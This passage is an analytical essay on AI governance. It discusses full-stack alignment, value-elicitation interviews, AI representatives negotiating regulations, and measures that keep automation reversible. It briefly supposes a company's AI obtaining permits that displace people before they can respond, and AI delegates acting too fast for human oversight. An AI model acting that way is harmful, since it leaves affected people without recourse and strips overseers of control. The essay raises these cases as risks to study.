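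Edelman and colleagues propose a programme of this kind called *full-stack alignment*, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. An AI system that perfectly obeys a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a platform might translate a user's wish for meaningful connection into a count of daily users, then advertising views, then quarterly revenue. At each stage, the institution has less information about what the user wanted.

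Edelman and colleagues say they can do this without imposing one vision of a good life. They would specify how to represent values but not which values people should hold, much as a grammar defines what counts as a sentence but not what people say. One possible rule is that a value must be part of living well, not just a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" would fail this test, while honesty might pass.

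Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview moves from a first answer, such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", to what the person would pay attention to when making the choice. Some people who began with the Bible went on to mention the girl's opportunities to consult a trusted mentor. Participants then judge which values are wiser in that situation, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

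This is encouraging, because a legitimate institution needs people to accept some decisions they didn't favour. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should answer other people, and they might be less accepting if their homes or incomes were at stake.

The grammar could also exclude some forms of dissent. Edelman and colleagues want to filter out slogans, which they think may express loyalty to a group or stand in for a more complicated position. But "No facial recognition in our town" is both a slogan and the kind of refusal that Dobbe and colleagues want designers to take seriously. An interviewer who records it as a concern for privacy is treating a rejection of the system as advice on how to run it.

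For regulation, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI representatives that know their constituents' values and can negotiate for them in real time. These would help in cases such as when a powerful company's AI obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond. Edelman and colleagues leave open how the representatives could remain legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight, and they describe the general approach as still mostly theoretical.

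### What each side must concede

A practice may not survive just because designers leave it alone. If people want human judges to go on deciding appeals, for example, somebody will have to require this, pay for it, and accept that courts elsewhere may be cheaper and faster. People who want to protect a practice also have to name the body that should act, because where no public body has both the power and the time to respond, saying that the public should decide leaves the decision with the developer. Some of the protection they want will also lead to deaths, as letting drivers override a speed limiter probably would.

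A good forecast does not give people the authority to redesign institutions. Warnings that an institution is about to fail are hard to check, and a company that issues one may also be selling the replacement. The remedy could also cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. If AI representatives negotiate regulations faster than voters can follow, the state depends less on human judgement, which is one of the changes Kulveit and colleagues fear. They too list AI delegates among the possible remedies, so they face the same difficulty.

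Both sides could support measures that keep later choices open. A legislature that allows a benefits office to automate its decisions could also require the staff to run the office without the software for one week each year. This would cost money and delay some payments, but it would show whether the staff could still do the work themselves. If they couldn't, the office would no longer be able to switch the software off in practice, even if it still had the legal right to.
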